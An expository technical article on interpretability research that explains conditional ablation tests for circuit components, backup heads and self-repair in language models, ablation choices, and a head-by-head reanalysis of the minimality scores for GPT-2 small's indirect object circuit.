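# Testing whether a circuit component is needed once other components have been removed

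## Background: circuits, ablation and why removing one component can mislead

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one task, such as choosing which of two names should come next in a sentence. Anyone who proposes a circuit has to show that every component in it is needed. Removing a component and checking whether performance drops can mislead, because the network may contain a backup that takes over and makes the component look useless. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed a conditional test, which first removes a chosen set of other components and then measures how much the component in question contributes.

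### Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads it and adds to it.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the stream. A head "attends" to the positions it gives large weights. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

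After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token. Because heads only add to the stream, we can calculate how much a head's output raises or lowers a given logit. This amount is the head's direct contribution, which excludes any effect the head has by changing what later components read.

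Wang and colleagues treat the full model M as a graph, with components as its nodes and the connections between them as its edges. A circuit C is a part of that graph that accounts for some behaviour. A node v is usually one attention head, but sometimes one head at a single token position.

Ablation, or knockout, replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the task. The crudest replacement is zero, which Wang and colleagues found gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. They instead used the head's mean output over sentences of the same form with unrelated names. A head that normally passes on "Mary" then passes on something name-like that doesn't identify which name it was.

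### The indirect object task

They studied indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. In the example above, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

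F(C) is this average when circuit C runs alone, with everything outside it ablated. F(M), for the whole model, is therefore 3.56.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so a faithful circuit has a small |F(M) − F(C)|. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit scored 0.46 lower than the full model, keeping 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is a stricter criterion than faithfulness. It requires the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly even after the same components are removed from both. For every set K of circuit components, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where C \ K means C without K. A faithful circuit can fail this test if it leaves out backup components that the model has.

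GPT-2 small has such machinery. Three name mover heads perform the last step of the task by attending to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copying it to the output. (Two negative heads, also in late layers, do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to.) To check that they had not missed any other name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only about 5% (about 0.18), much less than one would expect from removing the heads that perform this step.

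They then measured every head's direct contribution again, with the name movers removed. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. The researchers took the eight that had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they admit was arbitrary, and belonged to no other group, and called them backup name mover heads. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and include two that copy both names equally. The negative heads pushed less strongly against the correct name than before, and one began to push towards it.

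Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, so the exact figure depends on the set-up. The direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This further drop is better evidence that the backups compensate than the tripling is, since the tripling could in principle have been a side effect that did not influence the model's answer.

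### Self-repair in other models

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation, though it may have played a part in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

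Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to general text, in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but it was seldom complete. The amount of repair for a single head varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They also noticed that the backup name movers do move names on general text, so "backup" describes a head's role on one task rather than a fixed job in the model.

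Some self-repair occurs without backup components. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers, but warn that the figure is only indicative. Negative heads also contribute to self-repair. They act against the name that the name movers write, so they subtract less when less of that name is present. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed from GPT-2 small to the model's two negative heads, which leaves about three fifths for all the other later components.

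Work from 2025 and 2026 also finds self-repair in newer models, to varying degrees. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identified a form of it inside single heads. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so if two positions hold the same information and an experimenter suppresses one, the weight shifts to the other and the output hardly changes. They report this in all the language models they examined, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Gong and colleagues tested eight models other than GPT-2 on repeated sequences. In all eight, heads that gained importance after a removal completed the circuit better than the same number of random heads. In five, they also did better than the next heads in line with the same known function, which is a harder comparison.

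The effect of ablation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the indirect object task on six Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. They ablated heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the logit difference. The logit difference rose by about 0.05 in the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, and fell by about 0.38 in the largest, which has 12 billion.

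A further experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that large models still have backups, so removing a single component can still mislead. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they removed heads contributing about 0.85 logits, which lowered the output by 0.58. When they also held the responding heads at their normal outputs, the drop rose to 0.88. The backups were therefore still compensating substantially, even though the net repair was small. They were also harder to identify, since it took 34 heads to cover 90% of the helpful response, compared with a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model.

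Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes it in the middle and later layers of models for tabular data, but not in the early ones. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that ablating a group of early components together in transformers that reverse or sort sequences did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating each component alone. Further training can also strengthen self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning on the indirect object task increased the self-repair of one of the three name movers.

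Whether backups really are backups is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component goes. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of a true-or-false judgement. They turned the neurons' signal down by degrees, from normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to its reverse (λ = −1), and measured what later units contributed at each step. A unit that waits for a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most of the units followed a straight line instead:

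contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 it was negative, so they gave more support as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes. On this view, the intact model already contains the coupling, and ablation only brings out its effect.

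The two pictures overlap. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, so from outside it looks like a dormant backup. In both pictures, a component's contribution depends on what else is present, and that dependence is enough to make single removal potentially misleading.

### The dilemma

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an analogy from Judea Pearl, a theorist of causation. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. If only one soldier is held back, the prisoner still dies, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes both look innocent.

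Wang and colleagues give an example for circuits. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C1 and C2, and either is enough to produce the right answer. Let F be 1 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. Removing any single component leaves F at 1 because the other sub-circuit still works. Every component therefore has a measured effect of zero, but removing them all on that evidence would reduce F to 0.

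Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The two can match in their activation, in how the output responds to small changes in them, and in the effect of ablating each alone, and differ only after the primary components are removed. The backups in GPT-2 small are nearly, but not perfectly, dormant. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating each alone, the ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

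Rushing and Nanda think that important components should still stand out despite repair. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs in it, repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest. This argument is reasonable for general text, but they concede that repair may be complete on some narrow distributions, and most people look for circuits on narrow tasks. The argument also doesn't apply to the backup components, which have only a small effect in the intact model.

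A circuit can be faithful to the model without including the backups. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their main circuit. But when they knocked out whole classes of heads, the model kept far more of its performance than the simpler circuit did. An analyst who keeps only the components whose individual removal does harm will exclude the backups, and the resulting circuit will predict failure in cases where the model still works. If the analyst instead keeps components whose individual removal has no effect, that test can no longer justify excluding heads that really do nothing.

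## Setting up the test: formula, baseline, ablation value and threshold

Wang and colleagues call the criterion behind their conditional test minimality. For every component v in a circuit C, there must be a set K of other circuit components, K ⊆ C \ {v}, that makes this quantity large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The analyst runs the circuit with the conditioning set K ablated, runs it again with K ∪ {v} (K together with v) ablated, and takes the size of the difference between the two results. This is v's minimality score given K. If K is empty, the analyst ablates only v, and the test is unconditional.

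The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper misprints this formula. Leaving aside a stray bar, it reads |F(C \ {v}) − F(C \ K)|, which compares removing v with removing K. The caption of their chart of minimality scores has the correct version. Code that uses the misprint can pass useless components and give low scores to components that should score high. If v does nothing and K is essential, the misprinted score is |1 − 0| = 1, so v passes. In the paper's own example of two redundant sub-circuits C1 and C2, with v in C1 and K = C2, the misprinted score is |1 − 1| = 0. The correct formula gives |0 − 1| = 1, which matches the paper's description of the score as large.

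### How K can reveal or hide a component

Three circuits, each with two components, v and w, illustrate the effect of conditioning. In the OR circuit either component is enough for full performance, in the AND circuit both are necessary, and in the sum circuit each adds half of the performance.

| Circuit | F with both | F without v | F without w | F with neither | Score of v, K empty | Score of v, K = {w} |
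|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR circuit, removing v lowers performance only once w has been removed. In the AND circuit, v is needed when w is present, but removing w already reduces performance to zero, so removing v afterwards can't lower it further (a floor effect). In the sum, removing v has the same effect whatever K is.

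Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They sorted the edges that feed into a component into AND, OR and sum types (they call the last "ADDER"), then removed one or two edges of the same type and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. Removing two sum edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the sorting method, which put an edge in the OR group only if a search based on removals had missed it. The comparison of one removal with two is therefore better evidence for the AND and sum types.

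The table also follows from a general identity. Let D(S) be the drop in F when the analyst removes the set S from the intact circuit. The interaction between v and w is whatever damage their joint removal does beyond the two separate effects:

I(v, w) = D({v, w}) − D({v}) − D({w})

The effect of v given K = {w} is then D({v}) + I(v, w). The interaction is 1 in the OR circuit, −1 in the AND circuit and 0 in the sum, and adding it to the second-to-last column of the table gives the last column. Gong and colleagues prove that for larger sets, the effect of v after removing K equals its effect alone plus every interaction, of any order, between v and members of K. They state this for changes in logits in the full model, but the result is pure algebra, so it also holds for F in a circuit. They also measured that in GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as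 much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Since interactions can be positive or negative, a larger K is not always better. Suppose a circuit works if u works and at least one of v and w does, that is, (v OR w) AND u. Of the four possible conditioning sets for v, only K = {w} gives a score of 1. With K empty, the score is 0 because w keeps the circuit working when v is removed. With K = {u} or K = {u, w}, the score is 0 because the circuit has already failed without u.

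Which components K contains can therefore matter more than how much damage removing them does. Gong and colleagues showed this by repeating their search for backups with other heads removed instead of the name movers. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and effect on the output. With these sets, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

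### What a pass and a fail establish

A component v passes if at least one conditioning set K gives it a score above the threshold, regardless of its score with other sets. It fails only if every possible K falls short, and each head in a 26-head circuit has 2^25 of them, about 33.5 million. In practice, "v failed" means that no K the analyst tried gave v a score above the threshold. In the circuit (v OR w) AND u, an analyst who tried only three of the four possible sets could wrongly fail v.

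Trying more sets K can only raise v's best score or leave it unchanged. Two circuits are therefore hard to compare if one analyst tried one K per component and the other tried a thousand. The second circuit had more chances to pass, and some of its high scores may be noise, since F is estimated from a finite sample of prompts.

Completeness, unlike minimality, must hold for every K. One K that fails is enough to refute it, but it remains unproven however many others pass. Searching over more choices of K therefore makes a circuit look more minimal and less complete.

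### Metric, sign and threshold

An analyst should choose a performance metric before looking for K, because a component can matter on one metric and not on another. The logit difference stays the same when the logits of both names move equally. The two backup name movers that copy both names might therefore make "Mary" more probable relative to every word other than "John" and still score close to zero. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so removing a head that contributes a few tenths of a logit could have little effect on accuracy. KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved, so it includes both kinds of change, but it also includes changes to words unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues report both KL divergence and accuracy.

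The sign of the effect also matters. The effect of v given K is F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v})), which is positive when v helps. Wang and colleagues use the absolute value, so a component can pass by making performance worse. This is reasonable for the two negative heads. With one of them ablated, ablating the other, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), raises F from 3.13 to 4.07. The effect is −0.94, or 26% of F(M) in size, so the head plainly takes part in the behaviour.

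Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues tested it with the other two ablated, and removing it raised F from 1.91 to 2.11. The head passes with a score of 0.20, but given its role, removing it should have lowered F. It would fail a signed test with the same K. The absolute score shows only that a component has some influence, so a claim that the component helps needs a signed score.

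Setting the threshold means choosing a number and a denominator. Wang and colleagues count 1% of F(M), about 0.036 logits, as a non-trivial effect. Dividing by F(M) keeps the scale the same for every component and every K, but it can make a large relative effect look small. For example, head 7.3 is one of four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. With the other three ablated, removing head 7.3 lowers F from 0.43 to 0.24, which is 5% of F(M) but 44% of the remaining performance. Dividing by the remaining performance instead would make tiny differences look important when removing K nearly destroys the circuit.

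Neither denominator shows what score a useless component would get. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, address this problem for whole circuits. They ablate the circuit and, separately, a random set from outside it with the same number of attention heads and MLPs. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

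An analyst could set the threshold for a single component in the same way, by running the same test on random heads from outside C. In an isolated circuit those heads are already ablated, so the analyst would first have to add each one to C. The analyst should also make as many attempts to find a good K for each random head as for each real component.

### Nodes or edges

Ablating a head cuts all of its outgoing connections, including any outside the proposed circuit. If the circuit is a list of edges, ablating nodes therefore tests a larger circuit than the proposed one.

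In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits, each a set of edges, from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of each selected node than when they kept only the selected edges.

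A node can pass a conditional test because of a connection that isn't part of the claimed mechanism. For example, a head that supposedly works by sending information to the name movers might get its whole score from writing directly to the output. Testing edges removes this ambiguity but requires many more tests. The graph of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 80,581 edges, and a circuit that keeps about 4% of them still has some 3,500, each needing its own K.

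A similar problem arises if the claim concerns a head at one token position but the test ablates it at every position, because the measured effect can then include what the head does elsewhere in the sentence. The indirect object circuit, for example, has 26 heads, or 18% of those in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues include most of them only at particular positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

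### Isolated circuit or full model

In Wang and colleagues' definition, both runs take place inside the isolated circuit, so running C without K means running the full model M with K and everything outside C ablated. Even when K is empty, the test is therefore conditional on ablating everything outside C.

The choice of baseline changes which components pass. Suppose v is in C and its only backup is outside C. In the isolated circuit the backup is already gone, so ablating v has its full effect before any K is removed. In the full model the backup still works, and no K drawn from C can remove it. If v instead depends on a partner outside C, as in the AND circuit, ablating v has an effect in the full model but not in the isolated circuit.

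Removing all three name movers from the full model lowers its logit difference by only 0.18. In Wang and colleagues' appendix, removing them from the isolated circuit lowers F from 2.62 to 2.11, a drop of 0.51. The isolated circuit includes the eight named backups, so the larger drop suggests that other parts of the model also help to compensate. The comparison is rough because the starting value of 2.62 conflicts with the main text, where a gap of 0.46 from the full model implies that F(C) is 3.10.

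Heads outside a circuit can also push the model away from the correct answer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads therefore lowered the logit difference by about one. A test in the full model includes this effect, unlike a test in the isolated circuit.

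The isolated circuit is the right baseline for testing whether C contains anything superfluous, because that claim is about C. The full model is better for testing whether v matters to the model's behaviour, and Gong and colleagues use it to look for backups. Under either baseline, "everything outside C" needs a definition. Wang and colleagues ablate only attention heads and leave every MLP running. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so their isolated circuit depends heavily on MLPs that the minimality test never ablates.

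### The ablation value

A head's output can be split into its average over some set of prompts and a part that varies from prompt to prompt:

output(x) = average + variation(x)

Zero ablation removes both a component's mean output and its variation around that mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this distinction to explain why the two methods can disagree. In preliminary experiments on reasoning models, mean ablation lowered the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, whether the researchers ablated the heads they associated with reasoning or a comparison group. They therefore used zero ablation, but they treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads' complete output.

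Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. This value is realistic, but it may carry wrong information. A name mover that should pass on "Mary" might pass on "Susan" instead, and the model would then do worse than if it had received no name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by producing a combination of signals that it never met in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

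a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated and the original predictions

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*, so its average damage can't be lower. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

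On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, that extra damage made up most of the total. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. About two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value. Errors this large could put a useless component above a low threshold.

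More recent work suggests that the choice matters less when an analyst removes components from an otherwise intact model. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with zero and mean ablation on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit.

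The choice of ablation value matters far more when testing an isolated circuit, because most of the model then consists of replacement values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resample ablation. When the researchers removed the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. The 33% may be inflated, because zeroing the rest of the model also deletes components that oppose the prediction, which can leave the correct token with a higher logit than in the intact model.

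*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a case where the two kinds of test give different results under zero ablation. A comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70% of the model's accuracy when everything else was zeroed, yet zeroing the set itself reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The heads could do much of the task alone, but the model hardly needed them. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads.

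Wang and colleagues' minimality test uses the isolated circuit, so these results are a reason to repeat it with a second ablation value. Optimal ablation is the best justified of the four, but it takes a lot of compute here because the best constants depend on which other components are missing. An analyst would have to train new constants for K, for K ∪ {v}, and again for every other K. Li and Janson consider this impractical for search methods that evaluate one candidate circuit after another. A compromise that takes less compute is to search with mean ablation and then retest the successful sets with optimal ablation.

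### The reference distribution

Mean and resample ablation also depend on which prompts supply the replacement. For their indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. Every indirect object sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the signal from a head that marks repeated names, and the ablation would not remove it. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

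The reference prompts can change how much a component's importance depends on the rest of the model, which is what conditioning is meant to reveal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head both by replacing its output during a run on the normal prompt and by restoring its normal output during a run on the reference prompt. These methods resemble the two extremes of a conditional test, in which the rest of the model either works normally or lacks the task information. If the components' effects added up, both methods would give the same result.

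In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the reference prompts swapped the two names, but only 0.509 with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the latter figure fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a bound:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in the rest × curvature

The changes are the differences between a run on the normal prompt and a run on the reference prompt, and curvature is how far the later computation departs from a straight line. If the reference prompt alters the activations only slightly, interactions are small, and a component may get nearly the same score for every K even if it would be an important backup after a more thorough ablation.

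## Choosing K by hand: the indirect object circuit, head by head

Wang and colleagues chose K by hand for each of the 26 heads in their indirect object circuit. An appendix lists the sets they used, with F before and after removing v, so anyone can recalculate the scores and see how much each one depends on the choice of K. The minimality formula is correct in the main text of the paper's HTML edition, so the misprint mentioned earlier may affect only some copies.

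### The seven classes of heads

The choices of K depend on the roles that Wang and colleagues assign to the heads. These roles are easiest to follow in the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads at the second "John" provide the same position, but they depend on previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went". The induction heads then attend to "went" because it carries that information.

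S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) act at the end of the sentence. They read the position signal from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to both occurrences of that name. The other three classes are the name movers, their backups and the negative heads.

Wang and colleagues call head 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate token head, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads, because their attention spreads over several tokens. Head 5.8, for example, gives less than 10% of its attention to the token after the first "John".

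### The scores

The table below gives each head's signed effect and its score, which is the size of that effect as a percentage of F(M) = 3.56. For six of the backups, the appendix describes K only as all previous name movers and backups. The order can be worked out from the numbers, because each head's starting value is the final value of the head before it.

| v | Class | K | F(C \ K) | F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) | Effect | Score |
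|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | empty | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10.1% |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 0.35 | 9.8% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | −0.20 | 5.6% |
| 10.10 | Backup | the three name movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 10.6 | Backup | name movers, 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| 10.2 | Backup | name movers, 10.10, 10.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 4.5% |
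| 10.1 | Backup | name movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 3.4% |
| 11.2 | Backup | name movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 11.8% |
| 9.7 | Backup | name movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| 9.0 | Backup | "all name movers and negative heads" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| 11.9 | Backup | "all name movers and negative heads" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
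| 10.7 | Negative | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | −0.94 | 26.4% |
| 11.10 | Negative | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 | −0.80 | 22.5% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 21.6% |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 19.1% |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 17.4% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 5.3% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 32.3% |
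| 6.9 | Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 13.8% |
| 5.9 | Induction (fuzzy) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.74 | 20.8% |
| 5.8 | Induction (fuzzy) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 0.24 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 36.5% |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token (fuzzy) | 0.1, 3.0 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 29.8% |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 12.6% |
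| 4.11 | Previous token | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 27.2% |
| 2.2 | Previous token | 4.11 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 12.4% |

Every head scores above 1%. For 23 of them, removal lowers F. For 9.6, 10.7 and 11.10 it raises F.

### Removing the rest of the class

For 14 of the 26 heads, K is every other head in v's class, so the test measures what v can do when it is the only head of its class left. For example, when duplicate token heads 0.10 and 3.0 are ablated, leaving only head 0.1, F is 1.90. Ablating head 0.1 as well lowers F to 0.60, which gives it the highest score in the table, 36.5%.

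The scores also show that the effects of the duplicate token heads partly overlap. With none of these heads, the circuit scores 0.60. Restoring head 0.1 alone adds 1.30, restoring 0.10 alone adds 1.06, and restoring 3.0 alone adds 0.45. These gains sum to 2.81, but restoring all three together adds only 2.02, which brings the score to the whole circuit's 2.62. Because of this overlap, removing the heads one at a time from the intact circuit would tend to understate what each can do.

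The S-inhibition heads, by contrast, don't overlap on balance, since their separate gains sum to 2.26 and restoring all four together adds 2.38. Conditioning on the rest of the class therefore probably made little difference to their typical score. It was still reasonable to try, because the only way to find this out was to remove the class.

### Removing the negative heads

For the fuzzy induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, Wang and colleagues put the two negative heads in K instead of following the class rule. Without the negative heads, the circuit's F is 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. Removing 5.9 as well lowers F to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead lowers it to 3.83.

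The paper's only explanation for the switch is that some heads need a more careful choice of K. Wang and colleagues think that 5.8 and 5.9 amplify the position signal from other heads, which suggests a reason. Removing the rest of their class would remove 5.5 and 6.9, the main induction heads, and with them part of the signal. The amplifiers might then have little left to amplify, as in the AND circuit. This can't be the full explanation, though, because 0.10 supposedly works in the same way and scored 29.8% under the class rule.

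Removing the negative heads doesn't affect the position signal and should make its loss easier to see. When head 5.9 is removed, the name movers write "Mary" less strongly. The negative heads then subtract less, which hides part of the effect unless they have already been removed.

The definition allows such a K, but removing the negative heads shows only that head 5.9 matters in an altered circuit whose logit difference exceeds that of GPT-2 small. The conditional test was meant to detect a head whose job another head would take over if it were removed. Removing the negative heads cannot show this about 5.9, because they are not backups for the induction heads.

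The switch also makes scores within the class hard to compare. Head 5.9, the fuzzy head, scores 20.8% and head 6.9 scores 13.8%, but the performance left after removing K was 4.07 for 5.9 and 1.46 for 6.9. As a share of that remaining performance, the drop is larger for 6.9 (34%) than for 5.9 (18%).

### Removing heads in a chain

For the three name movers and six of the backups, Wang and colleagues let K grow. They removed one head, left it out, removed the next, and so on. F went through these values:

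2.62 → 2.26 → 1.91 → 2.11 → 1.88 → 1.65 → 1.49 → 1.37 → 0.95 → 0.81

The heads were removed in the order 9.9, 10.0, 9.6, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2, 9.7. Each head's effect is the change produced by its removal, so K for a given head contains everything removed before it.

A chain suits backups, since several of them may stand in for one another. But it makes each score depend on the head's place. Whatever the order, the nine effects must add up to the same total:

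sum of effects = 2.62 − 0.81 = 1.81

The order determines how much of that total each head gets. In the OR circuit described earlier, the component removed first scores 0 and the one removed second scores 1, although they are identical. The table uses one of the 362,880 possible orders of the nine heads, and the appendix gives no reason for choosing it.

The table gives both removal orders for the two negative heads but only one for the chain. Removing 10.7 first raises F from 2.62 to 3.27, and removing 11.10 first raises it to 3.13. Removing the other head then raises F to 4.07 in either case.

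| Order of removal | Effect of 10.7 | Effect of 11.10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, then 11.10 | −0.65 | −0.80 | −1.45 |
| 11.10, then 10.7 | −0.94 | −0.51 | −1.45 |

Removing either negative head has a larger effect when the other has already been removed. In a chain, whichever head was removed second would therefore look stronger. Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing each head with the other in K, so both scores in the main table are for a head removed second.

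They did not apply the class rule to the name movers. They tested head 9.9 with all its possible substitutes present, 10.0 with one removed and 9.6 with two removed. Head 9.9 is the only one of the 26 heads with an empty K, so its score is unconditional. The class rule would have given it K = {10.0, 9.6}, but the table has no value for that set.

Head 11.2 shows how hard it is to judge a head's importance from its effect in a chain. Its effect of 0.42 is the largest of the nine, above every name mover's. But it was removed eighth, after seven other heads that write names to the output. The remaining heads may have become more active by then, and the model's final rescaling amplifies whatever is left in the residual stream. If 11.2 had been removed fourth, its effect might have been much smaller, and one of the other backups might have had a larger effect instead.

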